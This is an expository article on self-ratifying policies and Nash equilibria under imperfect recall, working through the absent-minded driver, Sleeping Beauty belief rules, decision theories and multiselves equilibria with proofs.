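# Self-ratifying policies and Nash equilibria under imperfect recall

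## Forgetful agents, policies and the absent-minded driver

In decision theory and game theory, a policy is a rule that fixes how an agent will act in each situation she can recognise. A policy is self-ratifying if an agent who believes she follows it sees no reason to do anything else when she acts. This property matters little for an agent with perfect memory, because the policy that looked best at the outset still looks best as she carries it out. An agent who forgets, however, may be unable to tell two of her situations apart. The same rule must then cover both, and what she should believe about which situation she is in can depend on the rule itself. Her separate decisions then resemble those of players in a game who share a goal but cannot confer, and a self-ratifying policy amounts to a Nash equilibrium among these players.

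Much of the modern discussion starts from *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997), which drew a symposium of replies in the journal that published it. The paper's central example is a driver who cannot remember how many exits he has passed.

### Decision trees and forgetting

A decision tree shows everything that might happen in a decision problem, branching from a single root. At each branching point, either the agent chooses an action or chance selects the branch with probabilities the agent knows. Each complete path through the tree is called a history, and it ends in an outcome with a numerical utility for the agent.

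The tree alone does not show what the agent knows as she moves through it. Theorists represent this knowledge by sorting her decision points into information sets, which are groups of points she cannot tell apart. She knows which information set she is in, but if it contains several points, she does not know which one she has reached. The same actions must be available at every point in a set, since any difference would help her tell the points apart.

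An agent's experience at a decision point is the sequence of information sets she has met and actions she has taken on the way there. She has perfect recall if she has the same experience at any two points in the same information set. Otherwise she has imperfect recall, which means that at some point she lacks information she held earlier. For example, she may have forgotten the result of a coin toss or what she just did. Kuhn drew this distinction in 1953, but for decades afterwards game theorists mostly ignored imperfect recall.

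Piccione and Rubinstein use the term "absentmindedness" for a more radical kind of forgetting, in which the agent can reach the same information set more than once in a single run. On the second visit, she no longer knows that she has already been there and made a choice.

An agent can have imperfect recall without literal amnesia. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that a motorist might have a perfect mental picture of every junction and still fail to work out that he is at the seventeenth. They also recall an older reading, due to Isbell in 1957, on which the "agent" is an organisation whose members share the same interests and act at different times on common instructions. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) adds software that has to delete private data after using it, and a single program running on many devices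 that cannot exchange what they know. These cases share the structure of their information sets. Piccione and Rubinstein also assume that the agent cannot leave herself a note.

An agent in this position cannot plan to turn left at one decision point and right at another if she will be unable to tell which is which. She instead chooses a policy, which gives the probability of each action at each information set. (Game theorists call this a behavioural strategy.) A pure policy puts probability 1 on a single action at every information set. A policy's ex ante expected utility is its expected utility before anything has happened. It is the sum, over all paths through the tree, of the utility at the end of the path times the product of the probabilities along it. A policy is ex ante optimal if no other policy has a higher ex ante expected utility. Under absentmindedness, a path can run through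 the same information set twice, so the same probability can enter the product twice, which explains much of what is peculiar about the driver's problem.

### The absent-minded driver

A man sits in a bar, planning his drive home along a highway with two exits. His home is off the second exit, and getting there is worth 4. The first exit leads into a disastrous area, which is worth 0. If he drives past both, he cannot turn back and must spend the night in a motel at the end of the road, which is worth 1. He knows that the two exits look alike and that when he reaches one, he will not remember whether he has already passed the other.

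The driver has one information set containing two decision points, so his policy is a single number p, the probability of continuing at an intersection. If he always exits, he leaves at the first intersection and gets 0, and if he always continues, he ends at the motel and gets 1. No pure policy takes him home, because he would have to continue at the first intersection and exit at the second.

Suppose instead that he tosses a fair coin at each intersection. He then ends up in the disastrous area with probability 1/2, at home with probability 1/4 and at the motel with probability 1/4, for an expected utility of 1.25. In general he gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so

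V(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

The slope of this curve is 4 − 6p, which is zero at p = 2/3. V equals 4/3 there, the most any policy can achieve. The driver exits at the first intersection with probability 1/3, gets home with probability 2/9 and sleeps at the motel with probability 4/9.

Randomising helps the driver only if he makes a fresh draw at each intersection. If he tossed a coin once in the bar to choose between "always exit" and "always continue", his expected payoff would be an average of 0 and 1, which could never beat always continuing. Piccione and Rubinstein prove, following Isbell, that randomising can be strictly better than every pure policy only if there is absentmindedness. Without it, no path meets an information set twice, so expected utility is linear in the probabilities at each set, and moving all the probability to the best action never lowers expected utility.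 The absent-minded driver's two draws can differ, so he can sometimes continue and then exit, which is the sequence he needs.

### The puzzle in its pure form

Without the coin, the driver can only choose between exiting and continuing, and he should plan in the bar to continue, for a utility of 1. When he comes to an intersection, it seems reasonable for him to think he is equally likely to be at either one, since his policy is certain to take him past both. Exiting gives him 0 at the first intersection and 4 at the second. He therefore prefers exiting now, which has an expected utility of ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, to continuing as planned, which gives him 1.

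His preferences have not changed since he was in the bar, and he learns nothing new by reaching an intersection, since he knew he would reach one. He can't settle on exiting either. If he always exits at intersections, he never reaches the second, so this must be the first, where exiting leads to the disastrous area. He should therefore continue, and the reasoning repeats.

Piccione and Rubinstein see here a conflict between two principles that each sound almost obvious. The first is that a person who has chosen the best plan need not review it unless his information or tastes change. The second is that he should maximise expected utility at every moment, given what he believes at that moment. In ordinary cases of time inconsistency, such as a dieter who wavers at the sight of cake, a change of taste or new information explains the change of plan. The driver wants to change his plan even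 though his tastes are the same and he has learned nothing new.

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, do not accept that there is a paradox. They hold that the considerations at the planning and action stages differ but are not inconsistent. Moreover, "always continue" is no longer the best policy once the driver can randomise, which makes its instability less alarming. In their answer to the symposium, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) object to this appeal to randomisation. They argue that rationality is relative to a given set of options, which need not include a coin, so for them the pure case shows the paradox at full strength. That seems right, but it leaves open whether a driver who does have a coin faces any puzzle at p = 2/3. The answer depends on how he divides his belief between the intersections and what he thinks he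 would be changing if he departed from his plan.

### Thirder and halfer beliefs

At p = 1, an even split between the intersections seemed natural, but for other policies it is less obvious what the driver should believe. The standard illustration is the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Elga (2000) introduced to philosophers in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*. Researchers put Beauty to sleep for two days and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday; if tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday. After each waking, a drug makes her forget it. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

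One answer is 1/2, because she knew the coin was fair, she knew she would wake, and she has learned nothing since. The other is 1/3, because over many repetitions of the experiment, about a third of wakings follow heads.

Elga defends 1/3 without appealing to repeated runs of the experiment. If Beauty learned that the coin had landed tails, she should think Monday and Tuesday equally likely, since the two wakings feel the same to her. If she learned that it was Monday, she should give heads probability 1/2, because the researchers could toss the coin after Monday's waking without changing the problem, and a fair coin not yet tossed has an even chance of landing heads. Together these claims make the three possible wakings equally probable. A defender of 1/2 has to reject one of the steps. Most deny that Beauty's beliefs about the coin can change when she has ruled out no possible course of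 events.

Elga notes that the case already appears among Piccione and Rubinstein's examples. They gave a general rule for each answer and declined to choose between them.

*Thirder beliefs* give each decision point in an information set the probability that a run under the agent's policy reaches it, divided by the sum of these probabilities over the whole set. That sum is the expected number of visits to the set, and it can exceed 1 with absentmindedness. Each of Beauty's three wakings occurs in half of all runs, so each gets probability 1/3. Other writers call this rule generalised thirding or SIA, for the self-indication assumption.

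*Halfer beliefs* assign each history that passes through the information set its ordinary probability, conditional on the agent reaching the set, and divide that probability equally among the history's visits to the set. In Sleeping Beauty, heads keeps its 1/2, and the two tails wakings get 1/4 each. The rule is also called double halving, because a Beauty who then hears that it is Monday still gives heads 1/2. She applies the rule afresh to her new situation, which occurs once in each history.

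If the driver continues with probability 1/2, the two rules give different probabilities that he is at the first intersection. He reaches the first intersection in every run and the second in half of them, so the thirder probability is 1 ÷ 1.5 = 2/3. On the halfer rule, the history in which he exits at once has probability 1/2, and all of it goes to the first intersection. The histories in which he gets home or reaches the motel have probability 1/4 each and include both intersections, so half of each probability, 1/8, goes to the first. The total is 3/4. For any continuation probability p, the thirder figure is 1/(1 + p) and the halfer figure is 1 − p/2.

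| Probability of continuing | At the first intersection: thirder | At the first intersection: halfer |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| 2/3 | 3/5 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The rules agree in the last row, so the pure puzzle does not depend on which one is used. The other rows show an odder problem. In Savage's classical theory of expected utility, the states an agent is uncertain about do not depend on what she does. But the driver is at the second intersection only if he continued at the first, so that state depends on his action. Piccione and Rubinstein suggest that one way out of the paradox would be to reject maximising expected utility in cases of this kind.

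### What an agent changes when she changes her act

To decide what to do, the driver needs both beliefs about where he is and a view of what else would be different if he exited now. Decision theorists disagree about the second.

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act with the best expected effects. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), she should choose the act that would be the best news, counting what the act indicates as well as what it causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates the difference with a Prisoner's Dilemma between psychological twins. Each twin does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but each knows that they think alike. One twin's cooperating is good evidence that the other cooperates, but does not influence whether he does. EDT, unlike CDT, therefore favours cooperating.

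A forgetful agent is in effect her own twin. On CDT, as Tewolde and colleagues apply it to such agents, she assumes that changing her present act changes only that act, and that she follows her policy on every other visit to the information set. On EDT, she takes the change as evidence that she makes the same change on every visit. If the absent-minded driver plans always to continue, he expects a payoff of 2 from exiting under CDT but 0 under EDT, since a driver who exits at every intersection exits at the first.

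Updateless decision theory (UDT) avoids the question of where the agent is. Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, first stated the idea for a computer program choosing its output. The program should compare the consequences of returning each output everywhere it runs on the same input, without first discarding the possibilities that the input seems to exclude. For decision trees of the kind described here, Taylor (2016), in *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy*, takes UDT to mean computing the policy with the highest ex ante expected utility and then following it. The driver therefore continues with probability 2/3 without considering which intersection this is.

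In game theory, a Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can do better by changing her own strategy while the others keep theirs. The players might still all gain by changing together. For example, two friends are in equilibrium if each goes to the worse of two cafés because she expects the other there. The concept also applies to a single forgetful agent if we treat her decision points as players who all receive the same payoff.

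In a comment on Taylor's post, a reader observes that philosophers like self-ratifying decision theories, and asks why one should prefer the policy that is best in advance to other self-ratifying policies, some of which have a higher expected payoff once the agent is in the situation. This raises the questions of what makes a policy self-ratifying and whether being self-ratifying gives a forgetful agent any reason to follow it.

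## What it means for a policy to ratify itself, and why this is a Nash equilibrium

In the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983), the philosopher Richard Jeffrey introduced the idea of a choice that ratifies itself. An option is ratifiable if no alternative looks better once the agent supposes that she has chosen it. To check this, she works out what she would believe if she had made a final decision to take the option. She then uses those beliefs to compare carrying out the decision with doing something else at the last moment.

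Jeffrey was concerned with decisions that are evidence about things they do not influence, such as those of the twins in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If one twin supposes she has decided to cooperate, she will expect the other to cooperate too. She would then do better by not cooperating, so cooperation is not ratifiable. If she supposes she has decided not to cooperate, she will expect her twin not to cooperate either. Cooperating would then leave her worse off, so not cooperating is ratifiable. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent must choose a ratifiable option, but the definition is clear enough to apply to policies.

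Jeffrey's comparison makes sense only if an agent can decide on one act and perform another. This can easily happen to a forgetful agent, because she adopts a policy at one time and acts on it at others. When she supposes that she follows a certain policy, she learns how she acts on her other visits to the same information set. She also learns something about where she is, since her acts affect which decision points she reaches. A policy ratifies itself if, given what she learns by supposing that she follows it, she has no reason to depart from it now.

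### The test for a policy

The test has five steps.

1. Fix a policy and suppose that the agent follows it.
2. For each decision point, compute how often the agent gets there in an average run.
3. At each information set, turn these frequencies into thirder beliefs by dividing each one by their total.
4. For each decision point and each act available there, compute the expected utility of taking that act now and following the policy everywhere else, including on any later visit to the same information set.
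5. Average these values over the decision points in the information set, using the beliefs from step 3. The policy ratifies itself if, at every information set, each act to which it gives positive probability has the highest average.

If the policy mixes several acts at an information set, those acts must be worth the same. Mixtures don't need to be checked separately, because switching to a mixture for a single visit is worth the average of what its acts are worth, which cannot exceed the value of the best one. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024), by Tewolde and others, points out that this makes it quick to check whether a given policy ratifies itself.

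Finding a policy that passes can be harder. An agent with perfect recall can work backwards from the end of the tree, because what she should believe at a late decision point does not depend on her earlier choices. Piccione and Rubinstein observe that this independence fails under imperfect recall. The value of an act then depends on where the agent thinks she is, which depends on what she thinks she did earlier, and she can infer that only from the policy she is testing.

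Taylor states the test for an agent who moves through a series of states. Each state produces an observation, and the agent chooses her action on the basis of her current observation alone, until she reaches a final state with some utility. States correspond to decision points, and observations to information sets. For a policy π, the test uses three quantities:

- F_π(s), the frequency of state s, is the expected number of times the agent is in s during one run.
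- Q_π(s, a) is the expected utility of being in state s, taking action a, and following π from then on.
- SIA_π(s | o) is the weight of state s given observation o. It equals F_π(s) if s produces o, and 0 otherwise.

The policy passes if, for every observation o, every action a with π(a | o) > 0, and every alternative action a′,

Σₛ SIA_π(s | o) Q_π(s, a) ≥ Σₛ SIA_π(s | o) Q_π(s, a′).

Taylor leaves the weights unnormalised, so they need not add up to 1. For a given observation, they add up to the expected number of times the agent makes it. Dividing each weight by this total would give thirder beliefs but would not change which action scores highest, since it would scale every action's score by the same factor.

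The difference matters only for observations that never occur under the policy. Their weights sum to 0, so they can't be normalised and the agent has no thirder beliefs. With unnormalised weights, every action scores 0, so the condition holds whatever the policy prescribes.

This is convenient, but some foolish policies pass the test, even when the agent forgets nothing. Suppose an agent can either take 1 now or open a door, behind which she can choose between 10 and 0. Her policy is to take 1 now, and to take 0 if she ever opens the door. This policy ratifies itself. She is right to take 1 because, under her policy, opening the door would get her 0. Since she never opens the door, the test places no condition on her choice behind it.

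### The driver at p = 2/3

The best policy the absent-minded driver can choose in advance is to continue with probability 2/3. Under this policy, as a thirder, he believes with probability 3/5 that he is at the first intersection and 2/5 that he is at the second.

If he exits now, he gets 0 at the first intersection and 4 at the second. The value of exiting is therefore 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5.

If he continues now at the second intersection, he ends up at the motel, for a utility of 1. If he continues now at the first, he reaches the second, where his policy has him exit with probability 1/3 and continue with probability 2/3, for an expected utility of 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2. The expected utility of continuing is therefore 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5.

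The policy ratifies itself because exiting and continuing have the same expected payoff, as they must in any self-ratifying policy that uses both. For any continuation probability p, the same calculation gives an expected payoff of 4p/(1 + p) for exiting and (4 − 2p)/(1 + p) for continuing.

| Probability of continuing under the policy | Value of exiting now | Value of continuing now | Does the policy pass? |
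|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | No |
| 1/2 | 4/3 | 2 | No |
| 2/3 | 8/5 | 8/5 | Yes |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | No |

The two values are equal only at p = 2/3. If the driver's policy has him continue less often than that, he prefers to continue now, and if it has him continue more often, he prefers to exit. Neither pure policy ratifies itself, which is why the driver without a coin could not settle on either. With a coin, his only self-ratifying policy is to continue with probability 2/3, which is also the policy he would choose in the bar.

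Piccione and Rubinstein prove for decision problems in general that a policy that is best in advance ratifies itself. It is less obvious why the driver values his situation at 8/5 at an intersection when the same policy was worth only 4/3 in the bar. Treating his visits to the intersections as separate players partly explains the difference.

### Four names for one test

Economists, philosophers and computer scientists have arrived at this test in different ways and given it different names. Piccione and Rubinstein call a policy that passes "modified multiself consistent". The name refers to Strotz's (1956) approach to people whose tastes change over time, which treats such a person as a series of selves. Each self controls only her own decision and has to predict what the later selves will do. If each information set has one self, however, a single self controls the driver's choice at both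 intersections. Piccione and Rubinstein modify the approach by giving each visit its own self. The driver then assumes that his "twin-self" at the other intersection will follow the policy whatever he does at this one.

On this approach, the driver uses the same probabilities at both intersections only as long as he keeps to his policy. If he departs from it at one intersection, his behaviour over the whole journey may not match any policy he could have adopted in the bar. The test therefore compares his policy with some courses of action he could not have planned.

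Aumann and colleagues use the term "action-optimality". According to Piccione and Rubinstein's reply, the argument rests on two claims about the driver. He can determine his action only at the intersection where he is, and he knows that whatever reasoning convinces him there will also convince him at the other one. The first claim means that he must take his action at the other intersection as given. The second means that he must expect to act there with the same probabilities as here. Only p = 2/3 satisfies both requirements. Aumann and colleagues regard this as the only correct way to analyse the problem, whereas Piccione and Rubinstein regard it as one plausible assumption among others.

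Taylor calls the test "local optimality". Her setting is slightly more general than a finite decision tree. A run through a tree visits each decision point at most once, but in her setting an agent can return to the very same state, so a state's frequency can exceed 1. She requires only that the expected length of a run be finite.

*Imperfect-Recall Games* calls a policy that ratifies itself a "CDT equilibrium", because under causal decision theory an agent holds her other acts fixed when she considers changing this one. The definition covers games with any number of players. It measures the gain from a deviation ex ante, weighting each decision point by the probability of reaching it, as Taylor does, without dividing by the sum of these probabilities.

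This makes no difference to an exact test, but it matters if we allow small mistakes. Suppose a policy reaches an information set in one run out of a thousand and prescribes an act there that is worse than another by 1. An agent in that set would gain 1 by deviating. Judged from the start of the game, the expected gain is only 0.001, so the policy counts as very nearly an equilibrium. The paper favors the ex ante measure for teams and AI agents, on the view that they should care about the overall result. It grants that a human being might care more about her current self.

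Apart from these differences, the definitions agree. In a finite decision tree with one agent, modified multiself consistency, local optimality and CDT equilibrium pick out the same policies. They require every act the policy uses at an information set it reaches to be best there, and they place no condition on information sets it never reaches.

### Each visit as a player

The test for a policy has the same form as the condition for a Nash equilibrium if we treat each visit to an information set as a separate player whose payoff is the agent's utility. Each player chooses only her own act and takes the others' acts as given, so when the agent deviates in one act, only one player changes strategy.

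The analogy also requires players at the same information set to use the same probabilities, because they are all carrying out one policy. Game theorists call such an equilibrium symmetric. The policy is a best reply to itself, meaning that if everyone else follows it, a player cannot do better by deviating from it.

To represent absentmindedness correctly, the game must also leave each player unsure which player she is. If one player always decided at the driver's first intersection, another always decided at the second, and each knew her place, the first player would continue, the second would exit, and the driver would get home every time.

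Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, proposed a game that does so. Two agents act on the driver's behalf, and each is equally likely to be the one who acts at the first intersection. The other acts at the second if the driver gets that far. Neither agent is told the order, so when her turn comes, she knows only that she is at an intersection.

Suppose one agent continues with probability q and the other with probability r. Averaging over the two possible orders, their expected payoff is

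½[4q(1 − r) + qr] + ½[4r(1 − q) + qr] = 2q + 2r − 3qr.

When the agent who controls q raises it, the payoff changes at the rate 2 − 3r. She therefore wants to continue for certain if r is below 2/3 and to exit for certain if it is above 2/3. She is indifferent if r equals 2/3. In the only symmetric equilibrium, both agents continue with probability 2/3. Their expected payoff is 4/3, the same as under the driver's best policy.

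In Gilboa's game, thirder beliefs also follow from ordinary conditional probability. In the symmetric equilibrium, each agent has a probability of 1/2 of acting at the first intersection. Her probability of acting at the second is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, since the other agent must have gone first and continued. She therefore acts with probability 5/6, and given that she acts, the probability that she is at the first intersection is 1/2 ÷ 5/6 = 3/5.

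An agent's expected payoff rises from 4/3 before the drive to 8/5 when her turn comes, because she can then rule out the case where the other agent has already exited into the disastrous area for a payoff of 0. In that case, which has probability 1/6, her turn never comes. The average over both cases is 5/6 × 8/5 + 1/6 × 0 = 4/3, the expected payoff before the drive.

This explanation is incomplete for the real driver, however. He was certain to reach an intersection, so he rules out nothing when he gets there. He can use the agents' reasoning only if he thinks of himself as one of two selves who might not have had a turn. The formal match between the two problems does not show that he should think of himself this way.

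### An equilibrium the driver cannot use

Gilboa's game has another equilibrium, in which one agent always exits and the other always continues. If the agent who continues goes first, the other then exits and the driver gets home. In the opposite order, the driver ends up in the disastrous area. Each order has probability 1/2, so the expected payoff is 2.

Neither agent can improve on this alone. If the one who exits switched to continuing, the driver would always reach the motel, for a payoff of 1. If the one who continues switched to exiting, the driver would always leave at the first intersection, for a payoff of 0. Yet the equilibrium is worth more than 4/3, the most that any policy can give the driver. He can't carry it out, because he would have to act differently at the two intersections and can't tell which role he is playing. Self-ratification therefore corresponds to a symmetric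 equilibrium among the agent's visits, not to just any Nash equilibrium of Gilboa's game.

Piccione and Rubinstein take the asymmetric equilibrium as a sign that Gilboa has changed the problem. His game allows an agent to believe that her twin behaves quite differently from her, which makes little sense for a single driver. They also object that the game rules out by definition any control over what the driver does at a later intersection. If he cannot consider changing both acts, his plan in the bar cannot conflict with his preferences on the road. They doubt that anyone would picture the drive as a game between two selves who are equally likely to go first and each take the other's behaviour as given.

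The objection has force against Gilboa's claim that decision problems can and should be written so that no path crosses the same information set twice, because a modelling rule that forbids the driver's problem does not solve it. It has less force against the game as a piece of mathematics. If we require the agents to play alike, we can use the game to find the driver's self-ratifying policy correctly, whether or not the game describes how he thinks.

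The two-agent picture is also more natural when the agent is an organisation, as on Isbell's reading, because its decision points really belong to different people, who can each change only their own acts. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, consider their version of the test especially relevant to such organisations.

### Drivers in the laboratory

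Absentmindedness is hard to study in experiments because researchers cannot readily make people forget that they have just made a choice. Huck and Müller (2000), in *Absent-minded drivers in the lab*, argue that the standard methods of experimental economics can neither produce absentmindedness nor control for it. They tested Gilboa's game instead, with different people at the driver's two decision points, so that each pair made up one absent-minded driver. Subjects played repeatedly, either with the same partner throughout or with a new partner drawn at random each time.

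When subjects were randomly rematched with new partners, Huck and Müller found strong support for the equilibrium that matches the best policy the driver could choose in advance. Random rematching is a fairer test of that prediction because two people who stay together might learn to take different roles, with one always exiting and the other always continuing, and so reach the equilibrium that no single driver can use. Subjects who meet a new partner each time cannot arrange this.

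The result suggests that people can reach the symmetric equilibrium without a common plan. But the subjects were separate people, so they had good reason to take their partners' choices as given. The experiment does not show that one forgetful person would, or should, take his own other choices as given.

A later experiment gives some reason for doubt. Levati, Uhl and Zultan (2014), in *Imperfect recall and time inconsistencies*, asked participants in a game of absentmindedness for their strategies at the planning stage and again at the moment of action. Participants who had planned well, held their other acts fixed and reasoned correctly from there should have had no wish to change their plans. Instead, strategies were systematically inconsistent between the two stages in four variations of the experiment, with ten sets of parameters. Levati, Uhl and Zultan conclude that people who cannot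 commit themselves are liable to such inconsistencies in real decisions under absentmindedness. These results are evidence about how people behave and don't show which stage they got wrong.

### Games without a Nash equilibrium

Two kinds of equilibrium are relevant when several people play a game and some of them are forgetful. In an ordinary Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing her whole policy while the others keep theirs. A multiselves equilibrium requires only that no player can gain by changing a single act. With one player, an ordinary Nash equilibrium is an ex ante optimal policy, and every finite decision problem has one. But a game with two or more players and imperfect recall may have no ordinary Nash equilibrium in policies.

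In an example from Lambert and colleagues, the absent-minded driver is fleeing from a policeman, who waits either at the first exit or on the highway beyond the exits. A camera covers the second exit, so the driver is sure to lose if he leaves there. If he escapes, he gets 1 and the policeman gets −1, and otherwise both get 0. Suppose the driver continues with probability p at each exit, and the policeman waits at the first exit with probability q. The driver's expected payoff is then

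p²q + (1 − p)(1 − q).

Whatever q is, one of the driver's two pure policies beats every mixture, because a driver who mixes may continue once and then leave under the camera. So in a Nash equilibrium, the driver would have to always exit or always continue. If he always exits, the policeman should wait at the first exit, but then the driver should continue. If he always continues, the policeman should wait on the highway, but then the driver should exit. The game therefore has no Nash equilibrium.

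*Imperfect-Recall Games* contains an example in which nobody visits the same information set twice. A footballer taking a penalty chooses left or right before the whistle and again just before she kicks, having forgotten her earlier choice. She can score only if the two choices match and the goalkeeper jumps the other way. In an equilibrium, neither player could favour one side, since the other would exploit it. But if both players choose sides at random, the footballer's expected payoff is 0, and she could raise it to 1 by picking one side for both choices, so the game has no equilibrium.

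A player who could toss a coin at the start and remember the result would avoid this problem. The footballer could choose left twice on heads and right twice on tails, so the two choices would always match and the goalkeeper could not predict them. Game theorists call this a mixed strategy, and with mixed strategies every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, even under imperfect recall. But the player would have to remember the coin toss, and these players are assumed to lack that kind of memory.

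### Equilibria that always exist

Lambert and colleagues prove that every finite game has an equilibrium if each player can change only one act at a time. Their proof generalises Gilboa's construction. It replaces each player with a set of agents. An information set that a run can visit up to k times gets k agents, so the driver gets two. At the start, chance assigns the agents of each information set to the first visit, the second visit and so on, and the agents don't learn the result.

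In the new game, each agent acts at most once, so it has nothing to forget. Lambert and colleagues show that an agent prefers one act to another exactly when the original player, given thirder beliefs, would prefer it as a one-act deviation. The original players' policies correspond to the outcomes in which all agents from the same information set behave alike. To complete the proof, Lambert and colleagues extend an argument that Nash used for symmetric games to show that the new game has an equilibrium with this symmetry.

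In the multiselves equilibrium of the chase, the driver continues with probability about 0.62 at each exit, and the policeman waits at the first exit with probability about 0.45. The driver then leaves at the first exit in 38% of runs and stays on the highway to the end in another 38%, so the policeman is indifferent between his two positions. When the driver comes to an exit, he thinks it is the first with probability 0.62. Exiting and continuing are then each worth about 0.34 to him, so he has no reason to change his policy.

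In this equilibrium, the driver uses the worst possible policy against this policeman. He escapes with probability 0.38, but would escape with probability 0.45 if he always continued and 0.55 if he always exited. Changing a single act doesn't help him, because if he continues once, he may still leave under the camera later, and if he exits once, this may already be the exit with the camera. An equilibrium exists here only because the players cannot consider changing their whole policies.

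Lambert and colleagues define four kinds of multiselves equilibrium, each modelled on a standard concept in game theory:

- A multiselves *agent* equilibrium requires players to pass the test of self-ratification at every information set that the game reaches. It is the direct extension of that test to several players.
- A multiselves *Nash* equilibrium is stricter, though they find it somewhat contrived and relegate it to an appendix.
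- A multiselves *sequential* equilibrium also places conditions on information sets that the game never reaches. It does so by looking at nearby policies that give every act some small probability, so that players occasionally reach every set.
- A multiselves *perfect* equilibrium is the limit of equilibria in games where players cannot avoid making small mistakes, as those mistakes become rarer.

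Every perfect equilibrium in this list is also sequential, every sequential one is also Nash, and every Nash one is also an agent equilibrium, but the converses are false. Every finite game has a multiselves perfect equilibrium, so it has all four kinds. By contrast, under imperfect recall some standard sequential equilibria are not standard Nash equilibria, and some games have neither. If all players have perfect recall, the multiselves versions coincide with their standard counterparts.

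The stricter concepts matter because the basic test doesn't cover information sets that are never reached. Lambert and colleagues extend the chase by letting the driver surrender before he enters the highway, for a payoff of 0 to both. If he flees, the policeman can ram his car, for a payoff of −1 to both, or let him go on to the highway. In one agent equilibrium, the driver surrenders because the policeman would ram him if he fled. The policeman would regret ramming him, but the policy passes the basic test because he never has to do it. In a multiselves sequential or perfect equilibrium, the driver flees and the policeman lets him reach the highway. Requiring optimal choices even at unreached information sets would also rule out the policy of the agent who plans to take 0 behind the door.

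The existence proof relies on thirder beliefs because they make the one-act test agree with the preferences of the agents in the new game. Lambert and colleagues leave open whether such equilibria always exist if players form their beliefs by another rule.

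## Why the policy that is best in advance always ratifies itself

For a single agent, there is a shorter proof that self-ratifying policies exist. Every finite decision problem has a policy that is best in advance, and Piccione and Rubinstein prove that any such policy ratifies itself. Taylor proves the same for a slightly more general setting. In her title, *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy*, a UDT policy is one that is best in advance, and a CDT+SIA policy is one that ratifies itself.

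The result is not obvious, because planning and acting involve different calculations. In the bar, the driver compares whole policies and doesn't need to consider where he is. At an intersection, he forms a belief about where he is and considers changing one act while the other stays fixed. The proof connects the two calculations by looking at very small changes of policy.

### The proof

Let c be the probability that the driver continues at an intersection and e the probability that he exits. These must add up to 1, but it helps to treat them as separate variables at first. His ex ante expected utility, 4p(1 − p) + p², then becomes

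V = 4ce + c².

If c rises slightly while e stays the same, V rises at the rate 4e + 2c. This rate has one part for each intersection. Continuing at the first intersection is worth 4e + c, because the driver then either exits for 4 or continues for 1. Continuing at the second is worth 1, but he gets there only with probability c. Together these give

1 × (4e + c) + c × 1 = 4e + 2c.

Each part is how often he visits an intersection times the value of continuing there. Exiting works the same way. V rises with e at the rate 4c, which is 1 × 0 for the first intersection plus c × 4 for the second.

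We now set c = p and e = 1 − p. Continuing scores 4 − 2p and exiting scores 4p. When the driver moves a little probability from exiting to continuing, V changes at the rate (4 − 2p) − 4p = 4 − 6p, which is the slope of V(p) = 4p − 3p². Dividing both scores by 1 + p, the expected number of intersections he visits, gives the values he assigns to continuing and exiting as a thirder. So at an intersection he prefers to continue exactly when he would have preferred a slightly higher p in the bar.

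The argument for any decision problem has the same form. Ex ante expected utility is a sum over paths, and each path contributes its utility times the probabilities along it. To find the slope of V in the probability of an act a at an information set o, we apply the product rule, which gives one term for each place on a path where the agent takes a at o. Each term leaves out the probability of that one act. The probabilities before it multiply to the probability of reaching the decision point, and those after it give the chances of what follows. If we collect the terms that belong to the same decision point s, they add up to its frequency F_π(s) times Q_π(s, a), the value of taking a there and following the policy afterwards. Hence

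slope of V in π(a | o) = Σₛ F_π(s) Q_π(s, a),

where the sum runs over the decision points in o. This is the score that the test gives to a, before anyone divides by the number of visits.

Suppose a policy sometimes takes a, although another act a′ has a score higher by D. Moving a small probability ε from a to a′ changes ex ante expected utility by εD plus a remainder no larger than a constant times ε². If ε is small enough, εD outweighs the remainder, so the new policy is better and the old one was not the best in advance. A policy that is best in advance therefore never takes an act when another has a higher score, which is what it means for the policy to ratify itself.

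The remainder comes from runs in which the shift changes more than one act. Suppose the driver raises p from 0.50 to 0.51. The slope of V at 0.50 is 1, so a linear estimate gives a rise of 0.01, but V rises by 0.0097. The missing 0.0003 comes from runs in which the shift changes his act at both intersections. These runs matter even less when the shift is smaller. Although a change of policy applies to every visit, the effect of a tiny change is almost exactly the sum of the effects of changing each visit alone. An agent who takes her other acts as given can therefore still recognise whether a small change of policy would help. In decision-theoretic terms, Tewolde and colleagues say that a CDT deviation captures the dominant effect of a small EDT deviation.

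### What the test picks out exactly

Tewolde and colleagues make this argument exact by proving that a policy ratifies itself if and only if it is a Karush-Kuhn-Tucker point of the problem of maximising ex ante expected utility.

We can picture the possible policies as places on a piece of fenced land, where the height of each place is that policy's ex ante expected utility. The fence represents the rule that probabilities cannot be negative. A Karush-Kuhn-Tucker point is a place where the ground does not slope upward in any direction a walker could go. The ground at such a place must be level unless the place is at the fence, where it may slope upward only towards the other side.

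At each information set, there must be a number κ such that the slope of V with respect to an act's probability equals κ for every act the policy uses and is at most κ for every other act. These slopes are the scores in the test, so the acts in use have equal scores and no other act scores higher. At an information set that the policy never reaches, all the slopes are 0, which is why the foolish plan behind the unopened door passes.

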